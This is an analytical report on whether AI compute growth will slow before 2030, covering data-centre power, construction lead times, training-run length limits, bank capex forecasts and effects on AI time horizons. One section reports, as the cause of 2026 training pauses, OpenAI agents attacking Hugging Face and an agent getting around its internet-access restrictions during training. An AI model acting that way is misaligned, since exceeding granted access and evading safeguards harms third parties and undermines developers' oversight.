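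Epoch AI estimates that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued from New Carlisle's present size, the record would be about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest site Epoch tracks for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have under 2.3 GW. Developers may still announce a larger site and build it quickly, and they can spread a training run over several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. A leading run in 2030 would require one or the other, because even the lowest of Epoch's estimates for its power is more than 4 GW. That estimate comes from Epoch's work with the Electric Power Research Institute, described in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*.

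### Feasible, planned, contracted, under construction

Projects in the pipeline vary in how certain they are. A project is feasible if the world could supply it, even if nobody wants to pay for it. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a campus of up to 5 GW was feasible by 2030, and cited press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering one. Two years later, the largest planned site that Epoch tracks is about half that size.

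A planned project has a sponsor and a date. For example, DataVolt, a data-centre developer, signed a $5 billion agreement in 2025 for a 1.5 GW campus at Neom in Saudi Arabia, and Epoch AI's list of clusters reports a 2028 start for the first 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a large site costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including chips. On that estimate, the full campus would cost roughly $60 billion, so the agreement covers less than a tenth of it.

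A contracted project has a buyer who has promised to pay. In 2025 Microsoft signed a deal worth nearly $20 billion with the cloud company Nebius for computing capacity that runs into the 2030s. Such a contract makes the spending fairly safe but doesn't guarantee the date. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, rather than the $50 billion it had forecast, because some outside suppliers delivered late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason.

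Satellite images can show evidence of a project under construction, such as Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. A few months before November 2025, Epoch AI expected Hyperion to arrive in late 2029 or 2030. That November, it used construction progress and permits to forecast that the first phase would start in January 2028, and it now expects 1.6 GW there during 2028. Dates can move by more than a year in either direction after a project has begun.

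Someone who sees a half-finished data centre can be fairly confident of only about a third of the spending. Of Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt, about $30 billion goes on computer hardware and $14 billion on everything else, including land, construction and cooling. Companies can order chips long after construction starts, so they may still delay buying them or buy fewer.

### Lead times

Bigger projects take longer, and Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this would soon slow compute growth. Epoch estimated how long a developer waits at each scale of investment.

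| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Typical lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

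On these figures, lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. The researchers also assumed that investors would not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, since nobody knows what it would earn. They would instead pay for perhaps a tenfold increase and see how the resulting products sold before deciding on the next. As each step takes longer to build, investors wait longer for that evidence, and growth slows. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, the researchers put the date at about 2035.

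The five-year delay assumes that delays accumulate from one tenfold increase to the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, so a delay of one year per step would add only about two years without accumulation. Accumulation makes sense if a company waits for one project to finish before it commits to another, but companies now overlap their projects. New Carlisle already runs at about half its planned size while Amazon expands it, and Colossus 2 is at about 60%. The researchers were also unsure how long the delay per tenfold increase would be, and at one point gave it as eight months, possibly only four.

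Evidence on building speed since then is mixed. Epoch AI (2025) found later that year that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch's data. SynMax, a satellite data company, advises planners to stop assuming that larger sites take longer. But Epoch AI measures build times from when land clearing visibly begins, whereas a lead time starts at the decision to build. Buying land, getting permits and arranging a grid connection can come before the clearing. Fast construction therefore weakens the lead-time argument but doesn't refute it.

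Lead times are the best reason for treating compute growth over the next two years as largely fixed. If a large data centre takes two years to build, most of the capacity that will open in late 2028 must already be under way. A company that becomes more ambitious in 2027 can't do much to increase its 2028 capacity. Long lead times also make it harder to sustain exponential growth in later years.

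Existing commitments protect a planner better against unexpectedly high growth than against unexpectedly low growth. Companies can't add a chip factory in six months, but they can quickly cancel a planned one, as utilities did with nuclear plants in the 1970s.

### Do Epoch's two arguments conflict?

In 2025, one institute published both a forecast that compute growth would continue to 2030 and an argument that it would soon slow. The two are compatible for the first year or two because the lead-time essay, which argues for the slowdown, is mainly about a developer's total stock of compute. According to the essay, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking a larger share of that stock.

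They do conflict by 2030. If OpenAI's stock grew from $15 billion in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2035, it would be worth about $120 billion in 2030 at a constant growth rate, or perhaps $190 billion if growth started fast and then slowed. *AI in 2030* expects the cluster for one leading model to cost about $200 billion. A developer on the slower path would have to devote its entire stock to a single cluster, and even that might not be enough.

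The disagreement is mostly about how long investors will wait for evidence. *AI in 2030* forecasts that revenue will grow fast enough to justify each round of spending, while the lead-time essay forecasts that the evidence will arrive too slowly. OpenAI's reported capacity roughly tripled in 2025, which favours continued growth, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But it is too early for this to settle much, because the two forecasts differ most after 2027. They are also not independent checks on each other, since they come from the same institute and use largely the same data. That they still differ for 2030 suggests that compute growth to that year should not be treated as settled.

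### From 2027 to 2030

The three-question test for predetermined elements gives a different answer for each year.

Most of what will determine compute growth in 2027 has already happened. Companies will still have the chips they own now, data centers are under construction, and suppliers are filling orders. Companies could still cut chip purchases for the second half of the year, but their plans strongly suggest that they will spend more. Alphabet has said that its capex will rise significantly. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion, against $88 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the large cloud companies together. Growth in 2027 is therefore close to predetermined, though its rate could still vary.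 Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of the year.

For 2028, the data-centre buildings are more firmly committed than the chips that will fill them. Oracle, for example, expects its data-centre capacity to exceed 10 GW by the end of its 2028 financial year. It also expects its capex to peak in financial 2027 and 2028 and fall in financial 2029.

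Most of the growth in 2029 is not yet committed, because companies will choose most of that year's sites in 2027 and 2028, after they have seen the returns on current ones. For 2030, the decisions already made do more to limit growth than to guarantee it. A new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years to build and a transmission line about ten, so any that are to help by 2030 must already be in progress. Gas and solar plants take under two years, so companies can still add power if they want it. How much of the possible capacity they will use is still uncertain.

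If the stock grew 2.6-fold over the past year, about 60% of today's compute is less than a year old. To estimate roughly how much growth depends on later decisions, the table compares buying the same amount of new compute every year with continuing at the current growth rate. Both cases ignore chips that wear out, and even constant purchases aren't guaranteed, since companies could buy less.

| Year | Committed as of November 2026 | Depends on decisions not yet taken | Stock at year end, constant purchases (end of 2026 = 1) | Stock at year end, 2.6× a year |
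|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Existing chips; most buildings; many chip orders; Colossus 2 due to reach 1.5 GW | Chip orders for the second half; how much capex rises; how much compute goes to training | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2028 | Large sites under way, including Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and Hyperion; some long contracts | Most of the chips to fill them; late expansions; whether one developer uses several sites for one run | 2.2 | 6.8 |
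| 2029 | Later phases of some sites; part of the long-term purchase promises | Most new sites and chips; upgrades to chip factories; whether others follow Oracle in cutting capex | 2.8 | 18 |
| 2030 | A ceiling from chip factories and transmission lines already in progress; contracts that run into the 2030s | Nearly all purchases; new gas and solar power; whether anyone pays for a run of 10^29 FLOP or more | 3.5 | 46 |

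## What could slow compute growth before 2030?

By 2029 most compute growth will depend on purchases that companies have not yet decided to make, and they may decide to make fewer. Developers have also kept the largest training runs growing partly by making them longer and giving them a larger share of the world's chips. Neither can increase forever, and growth could slow when either stops. It could also slow if investors stop paying for faster expansion, or if companies and governments deliberately hold back.

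### Training runs stop getting longer

Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute. But according to Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, a developer who starts a very long run today will be overtaken by one who starts later with better chips and algorithms.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget, must finish by date T, and buys its chips when it starts, at date S. If compute per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the run's total compute is proportional to (T − S) × e^(gS). Starting a day later loses a day of running but gives slightly more compute on each remaining day. The two effects balance when the run length, T − S, is 1/g, whatever the deadline.

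Epoch AI estimates that the compute chips provide per dollar grows 1.35-fold each year. On that basis alone, the optimal training run would last more than three years. But better algorithms also make each FLOP about three times as effective each year, and the model counts this gain in the same way. The combined growth rate is ln(1.35 × 3), or about 1.4 a year, and the optimal length is its inverse, 0.71 years or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the largest runs keep lengthening at the present rate, they will reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

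Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training compute for frontier language models had grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, and would have grown 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted the same time. The second estimate uses only the 19 models with enough data, and its interval is 2.3 to 4.3. It should nearly match the growth in the computing power used for frontier runs, which was 2.4-fold a year. At these two rates, each year without longer runs would leave the largest run a third to a half smaller than the trend implies.

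Developers do not seem to choose run lengths the way the model assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, by a student whom Epoch researchers were mentoring in 2023, compares the model with 95 past runs. The chips used were on average two and a half years behind the newest, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. New chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few weeks rarely brings better ones. Developers also keep using their chips after a run ends, which the model does not account for. The student was more than 95% confident that the model misdescribes past decisions.

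The model's limits were more accurate than its reasoning. The longest run in the student's data lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months. In a comment on the post, a defender of the model agreed that developers mostly weigh an AI model's improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

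Epoch estimates that training runs will reach that looser limit, a year, around March 2029. It gives one interval of February 2028 to November 2030 and another of 2026 to 2036. The limit also depends on how fast algorithms improve. The best run would last under six months if they improved sixfold a year, and about a year if they improved only twofold.

Training runs are nonetheless almost predetermined to stop getting longer at some point. If runs reached 8.6 months in May 2027 and kept lengthening 1.4-fold a year, they would last about 29 months by the end of 2030, and a developer would wait more than two years for a model while competitors released several. The date is uncertain, but a scenario in which runs keep lengthening until 2030 needs a special reason.

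Developers can respond by using more chips. They can build larger clusters faster, add new chips partway through a run, or spread a run over several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. Each of these increases the share of the world's chips that one run uses.

### The largest run can't keep taking a bigger share

Once training runs stop getting longer, the largest run can grow faster than the compute stock only by using a rising share of it. That share is now only about 2.5%, so it has room to rise. A ceiling of 25% is reasonable for this calculation, given the roughly 26% in Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility study.

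If training compute grows 5 times a year and the stock grows 2.6 times, the largest run's share of the stock grows about 1.9 times a year (5 ÷ 2.6). At that rate it would rise from 2.5% to 25% in about three and a half years. The table shows the same calculation for other growth rates, and all of these figures assume that run length stays fixed.

| Growth of the compute stock per year | Years to reach a 25% share if training compute grows 4× a year | Years if it grows 5× a year |
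|---|---|---|
| 3.3× (average since 2022) | 12 | 5.5 |
| 2.6× (past year) | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 1.3× (roughly 2029, if yearly purchases stop growing) | 2.0 | 1.7 |

At recent growth rates, training compute would reach the ceiling set by the stock in 2030 or later. That date depends heavily on how fast the stock grows. If purchases slowed, training compute would reach the ceiling in about two years. After that, it could grow no faster than the stock, so its growth would fall from 5 times a year to 2.6 times or less.

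A developer also needs access to that many chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 40% in two and a half years and more than 80% in five. Their demand may already be straining supply, since the price of renting a chip for an hour had risen by about 30% in 2026. OpenAI's plans imply slower growth. If its forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, rather than tripling as before.

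Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they can keep quadrupling their own each year only if the world's total also quadruples. A dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, so spending would have to roughly triple annually. Starting from Epoch's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of current annual world output. Epoch concluded that compute growth would slow unless AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

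Vladimir Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the cost of a single system in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Developers trained the leading models of 2024 on about 100,000 newer chips, and Nesov expected OpenAI's Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of a still newer generation in 2026. The increase in computing power from 2022 to 2026 would be 160-fold, or about 3.55 times a year.

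The cost of the leading system rose 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. If that continued, the cost would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had passed important capability thresholds by then. If budgets stopped growing, the largest system would grow only as fast as chips improve per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculated that developers would then need another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase he expected between 2022 and 2028.

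Current construction plans fall a little short of his figure for 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest site Epoch tracks for that year, would cost about $100 billion at Epoch's estimated cost per gigawatt.

Nesov's readers disputed how far growth would fall. One expected chipmakers' profit margins to shrink once buyers competed less, which could cut the cost of a data centre by 30% to 60%. Another multiplied the expected yearly growth in chip production (1.3) and improvement in the chips (1.2) to get growth of 1.56 times a year. Nesov answered that cheaper chips would be a one-time gain, worth less than three of his 22 years. He is right about the long run, but a one-time gain around 2029 would matter a lot in a scenario that ends in 2030.

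### Investors stop paying for faster growth

The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, largely decide how fast the world's stock of AI compute grows. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If a few of these companies scaled back their plans, total growth would slow.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan to spend more in 2027. NDTV Profit gives their expected total as $1.04 trillion, nearly 50% more than the roughly $700 billion that The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* gives for 2026. With 30% more compute per dollar, the 2027 spending would buy about 1.9 times as much new compute as in 2026. Annual additions would still grow, but more slowly than their recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

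Other totals for 2027 run as high as $1.5 trillion, mainly because forecasters count different companies. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026) reports the views of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the London research firm Entext. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports a forecast from the credit-rating agency Moody's, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one from the market researcher TrendForce, and Asianet Newsable reports one from the Swiss bank UBS. For 2028, ANI's *AI spending growth seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software* gives Morgan Stanley's forecast, and 文 (2026), in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近*, gives one from the consultancy Capital Economics. All are press accounts of research written for clients, so outsiders can't check the methods.

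| Forecaster | What it counts | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $1.0tn | – |
| Goldman Sachs | Hyperscalers' AI capex | $1.2tn, up 50% | – |
| Entext | Hyperscalers | up about 25% | – |
| UBS | All AI capex | $1.4tn, up 40% | $1.5tn, up 7% |
| JPMorgan | AI-related capex | $1.4tn, nearly double | levels off |
| Morgan Stanley | Hyperscalers and smaller AI clouds | up 61% | up 14% |
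| TrendForce | Nine providers, four of them Chinese | over $1.5tn, up 60% | – |
| Capital Economics | AI investment | – | down about 10% |

The forecasters disagree widely about 2027 but much less about 2028, when none in the table expects spending to grow by 15% or more. Most coverage presents UBS as the optimist because it expects AI investment to support share prices and thinks delayed projects and mergers among smaller providers are more likely than a collapse. But UBS also forecasts that spending growth will fall from 40% to 7% in a year. JPMorgan's strategists expect a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028 when the outlook for the next quarter's spending is basically flat.

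Some of that agreement is probably habit. Companies seldom give spending plans more than a year ahead, and analysts without guidance tend to assume that growth returns to normal. TrendForce has raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%, and UBS has raised its totals for both 2026 and 2027. The 2028 forecasts could rise in the same way, so they are weaker evidence than the number of banks behind them suggests.

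Even so, they allow a rough estimate of how much compute a spending slowdown would remove. The next table starts from the compute stock at the end of 2026 and assumes that each dollar buys 30% more compute every year. It ignores retired chips and the delay between paying for a chip and running it. The second row uses Morgan Stanley's growth rates for 2027 and 2028. For 2029 it uses the growth implied by the bank's later estimates of $1.6 trillion for 2028 and $1.8 trillion for 2029, and it repeats that rate in 2030. The third row uses UBS's 40% growth for 2027, a 10% fall in 2028, and flat spending afterwards.

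| Compute stock (end of 2026 = 1) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.6× a year | 2.6 | 6.8 | 18 | 46 |
| Morgan Stanley's spending path | 2.3 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 11 |
| Spending falls 10% in 2028, then stays flat | 2.1 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 7.3 |

On Morgan Stanley's path, the world would have about a quarter as much compute at the end of 2030 as it would on trend. This could happen without a fall in spending. Even in the bottom row, the stock of compute grows sevenfold in four years, because a company that spends the same amount each year still adds chips, and the chips improve each year.

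The 30% assumption could be wrong in either direction. *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Gartner attributes part of the rise in spending to more expensive memory, and that one of its analysts thinks the problem could last until 2030. Higher prices would make each dollar buy less. But JPMorgan expects spending to shift from buildings to chips, which would let a flat budget buy more compute. It estimates that by 2031 companies could need four times as much financing for chips as for powered buildings.

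Several signs suggest that financing is getting harder. PYMNTS calculated that the five largest spenders paid $31.8 billion more for property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The Business Times reports that the hyperscalers issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September an equity analyst expected the four largest to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than they would generate. Their spending for 2026 and 2027 now adds up to about $1.7 trillion, so the $1.8 trillion projection already looks low.

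Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, has argued that the boom may end much earlier than planned. According to NDTV Profit, he cites the higher interest that investors have demanded since October on bonds from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. He also cites a jump in the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle and CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and negative cash flows of $35 billion at Amazon and $9 billion at Alphabet. This evidence comes from actual prices and accounts, but it mostly shows that borrowing has become more expensive. Moody's also expects higher financing costs to restrain spending eventually, especially at weaker companies, but judges that most hyperscalers can take on more debt.

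Fund managers have become more pessimistic about AI investment. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that 52% of those surveyed by Bank of America between 6 and 12 November expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. That was up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. A record net 38% thought companies were overinvesting.

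The 52% is the share of 169 managers who expect a cut, and it shows little about how likely each of them thinks a cut is. A cut by any one company would count, even one as minor as Microsoft's recent $5 billion reduction for late deliveries. Only 16% of the managers wanted companies to raise capex, so some may be predicting what they would like as shareholders.

Evidence of demand points the other way. Asianet Newsable reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in a year and Microsoft Azure's grew 48%. PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their company's AI budget. But the survey ran between May and July, before technology shares fell in the autumn. Conditions that would change UBS's view include a marked slowdown in AI developers' revenue, emptier data centres, and better algorithms that sharply reduce the compute customers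 need.

Most of these forecasters have a financial interest in the market they are forecasting. JPMorgan expects AI companies to raise $450 billion in investment-grade bonds in 2027, and banks earn fees for arranging such sales. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and UBS advise clients who own the shares, and Jefferies earns commission when worried clients trade. Companies pay Moody's to rate their debt, and TrendForce and Gartner sell research to the industry. On balance, the fund managers still held more technology stock than their benchmarks after selling a good deal of it. Banks that profit from the boom have little reason to forecast a plateau, so the slowdown in JPMorgan's and UBS's figures deserves more weight than their optimistic commentary.

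### Companies and governments hold back

In 2026 leading developers paused some of their training for safety reasons. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the change to an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI added that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

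In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI went further and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

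Short pauses remove little compute. If the largest run grows 5 times a year, a two-week delay makes it about 6% smaller at any given date, and a three-month delay makes it a third smaller. A year's delay would make it 80% smaller, but no pause announced in 2026 was close to that long. Developers also keep their chips during a pause and can use them for other work, so they may later catch up.

The pauses have had no visible effect on purchases either. Capex kept climbing in the quarter when they happened, but companies had ordered that equipment long before, and pausing a run leaves chip orders in place. Plans made after the pauses are better evidence. Alphabet kept its 2026 spending plan in its next results, and Meta raised the lower end of its own.

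Calls to slow down are similarly limited. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators could delay a risky run, but they don't limit how many chips a company buys. Coordinating the industry's pace could limit purchases, but only if competitors join, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. In February, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

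The pauses do affect the answer to the third question in the test for predetermined elements, which is whether any actor could still stop the growth. OpenAI halted its most important training within days of finding a problem. Anyone who treats the growth of training runs as fixed until 2030 must therefore argue that companies won't pause for longer, not that they are unable to.

Voters and local governments may slow compute growth more than the developers do. Local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of projects in the first half of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited by The Business Times. After the American midterm elections in November, Morgan Stanley moved 20% of the data-centre capacity it had expected in 2028 to 2029, according to ANI's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast*. The bank expects new state administrations, particularly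 in Texas and Ohio, to set new requirements for developers.

On the Morgan Stanley path in the table above, delaying a fifth of 2028's new compute would leave the stock about 9% smaller at the end of that year. The stock would recover during 2029 if the delay lasted only a year. The bank kept its spending forecast unchanged, so it is treating the opposition as a delay. The opposition would become a lasting limit if more states followed and developers couldn't build elsewhere.

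### Several limits could arrive together

The limits on run length, the largest run's share of the chip stock, and spending are connected, and all three are likely to tighten between 2027 and 2030. When runs stop lengthening, developers need more chips to stay on trend, so the largest run's share rises faster. If spending slows at the same time, the stock grows more slowly and the share has to rise faster still. The next table adds three limits to the 5 times trend, one at a time: runs stop lengthening in May 2027, the largest run's share stays at its present level, and spending follows the Morgan Stanley path.

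| Assumption | Largest run at the end of 2030 (end of 2026 = 1) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 625 | 5.0× |
| Runs stop lengthening | about 190 | 3.7× |
| And the share of the stock stays constant | about 50 | 2.7× |
| And spending slows | about 13 | 1.9× |

The last row is a pessimistic combination, since developers would have good reason to raise the share. If the largest run used ten times its present share by 2030, it would be about 130 times larger than in 2026, an average growth of 3.4 times a year. The largest run could therefore keep growing quite fast through a spending slowdown, but this would leave less compute for every other use.

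Political opposition and investors' worries have already reinforced each other. CNA attributes the recent fall in technology shares to fears that spending on data centres would slow after the midterms. Further training pauses might have a similar effect if they delayed products whose revenue lenders were counting on. JPMorgan's strategists say most of the money raised in 2027 will pay for 2028's projects, so a bad year in the bond market would slow data centre construction about a year later.

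Some of the limits partly offset each other. In the model of run length, rising budgets make long runs less attractive because developers can wait for a bigger budget. The 2023 test of the model puts the longest worthwhile run at 5.4 months with rising budgets and about 10 months without them, so a spending slowdown would make longer runs worthwhile. Weak demand from customers would also leave chips idle, and a developer that still had money could rent them cheaply for training. A spending slowdown would probably slow growth in the total stock first, and in the largest run later and by less.

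There seem to be no published probabilities that training compute or AI spending will reach a given level by 2028 or 2030. Epoch AI has projected how many large models developers will release by 2030 under conservative and aggressive scenarios for investment in the largest training run, but it gives ranges without probabilities. The bank forecasts are single numbers, and Bank of America counted opinions about one company's next announcement. A scenario writer who wants a probability of a slowdown will have to estimate and justify one.

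## How much would slower compute growth change AI by 2030?

A slowdown deserves its own branch only if it would change what AI can do in the years a scenario covers. One way to estimate its effect is to calculate how far behind the trend a developer would fall. The table below illustrates this, with a developer's compute at the end of 2026 set to 1.

| Compute path from the end of 2026 | Compute at the end of 2030 | Distance behind trend at that date | When it reaches the trend's 2030 level |
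|---|---|---|---|
| Trend: 4× a year | 256 | – | End of 2030 |
| Late slowdown: 4× a year for two years, then 1.5× | 36 | 1.4 years | Late 2035 |
| Slower growth: 2× a year | 16 | 2 years | End of 2034 |

If the trend continued, compute would reach 36 in the summer of 2029, so a developer that doesn't reach that level until the end of 2030 would be 1.4 years late. The spending forecasts imply a similar delay. Under Morgan Stanley's forecast, the world's compute stock would be about 1.5 years behind its trend by the end of 2030.

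A slowdown in compute growth looks mild or severe depending on how the delay is measured. A developer with a seventh of the trend's compute in 2030 is only 1.4 years behind the trend, because compute growing fourfold a year increases sevenfold in that time. But if the developer's compute grows 1.5-fold a year, it needs almost seven years to achieve the 16-fold increase that takes two years on trend, so it reaches the level due in 2030 nearly five years late. AI's abilities would be delayed as much as compute only if they follow it closely.

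### A model in which AI progress follows compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how slower compute growth would affect AI ability. They measured ability by time horizon, the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the measure using mostly software tasks. METR (2026) found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

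The argument has four steps:

1. A system's horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms (A). The horizon therefore grows at a rate of ε × (growth of C + growth of A), where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own (E). The pace of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ reflects how much extra experiments help and β how much harder each new improvement is to find. Dividing by A gives its growth rate, A^(−β) × E^λ. That rate stays steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows at λ/β times the rate of E.
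3. Training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate, g. The horizon then grows at a rate of ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. Horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute each grew at a steady rate up to 2025, so ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is a fixed multiple of compute's.

In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold growth is twofold growth. A horizon that doubles every seven months on trend would double every fourteen months on the slower path in the table. With the researchers' estimate of ε (0.45) and the λ/β value they quote for OpenAI (0.95), the horizon at the end of 2030 would be about a sixth of its trend length after the late slowdown, and about a twelfth with slower growth throughout.

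The researchers tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute. If ε is constant, their horizons should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in each family. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for each family's level on each test. Adjusting for how well each model balanced size and training data raised this to 95%. But the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. They called the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

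These dates are based on OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. AI reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks about two years later than it would if the past trend continued. On one-month tasks, it reaches 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than on trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If larger models also bring diminishing returns, as the levelling off may indicate, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

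The test on Llama and Qwen covers only the link from training compute to horizon. The link from experimental compute to better algorithms is an assumption, and the steady trends up to 2025 can't test it, because anything else that grew steadily in those years would fit them equally well. When the researchers added human staff to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But if algorithms kept improving at the researchers' estimated 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter.

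The model also assumes there is no loop in which AI systems improve AI without more compute. The researchers say that their forecasts hold only until such a loop begins.

### Horizons since 2024 have outpaced the model

METR's January 2026 update estimated that AI time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or grown about 17-fold a year. OpenAI spent about 80% more on R&D compute in 2025 than in 2024, which bought about 2.3 times as much compute. Its compute and horizons had previously grown at nearly the same rate, so the model would have predicted horizons a little over twice as long.

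The comparison is rough because it matches one company's compute with the best models from every company. The horizon figures are also uncertain. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, horizons probably grew much faster than compute.

Epoch AI noted in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. METR later estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an incremental development of GPT-5, at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which it judged to be on trend.

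One plausible explanation is that developers shifted compute into post-training, which would give only a temporary gain. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, further progress of this kind requires more total compute, and the model's link between compute and horizon could hold again.

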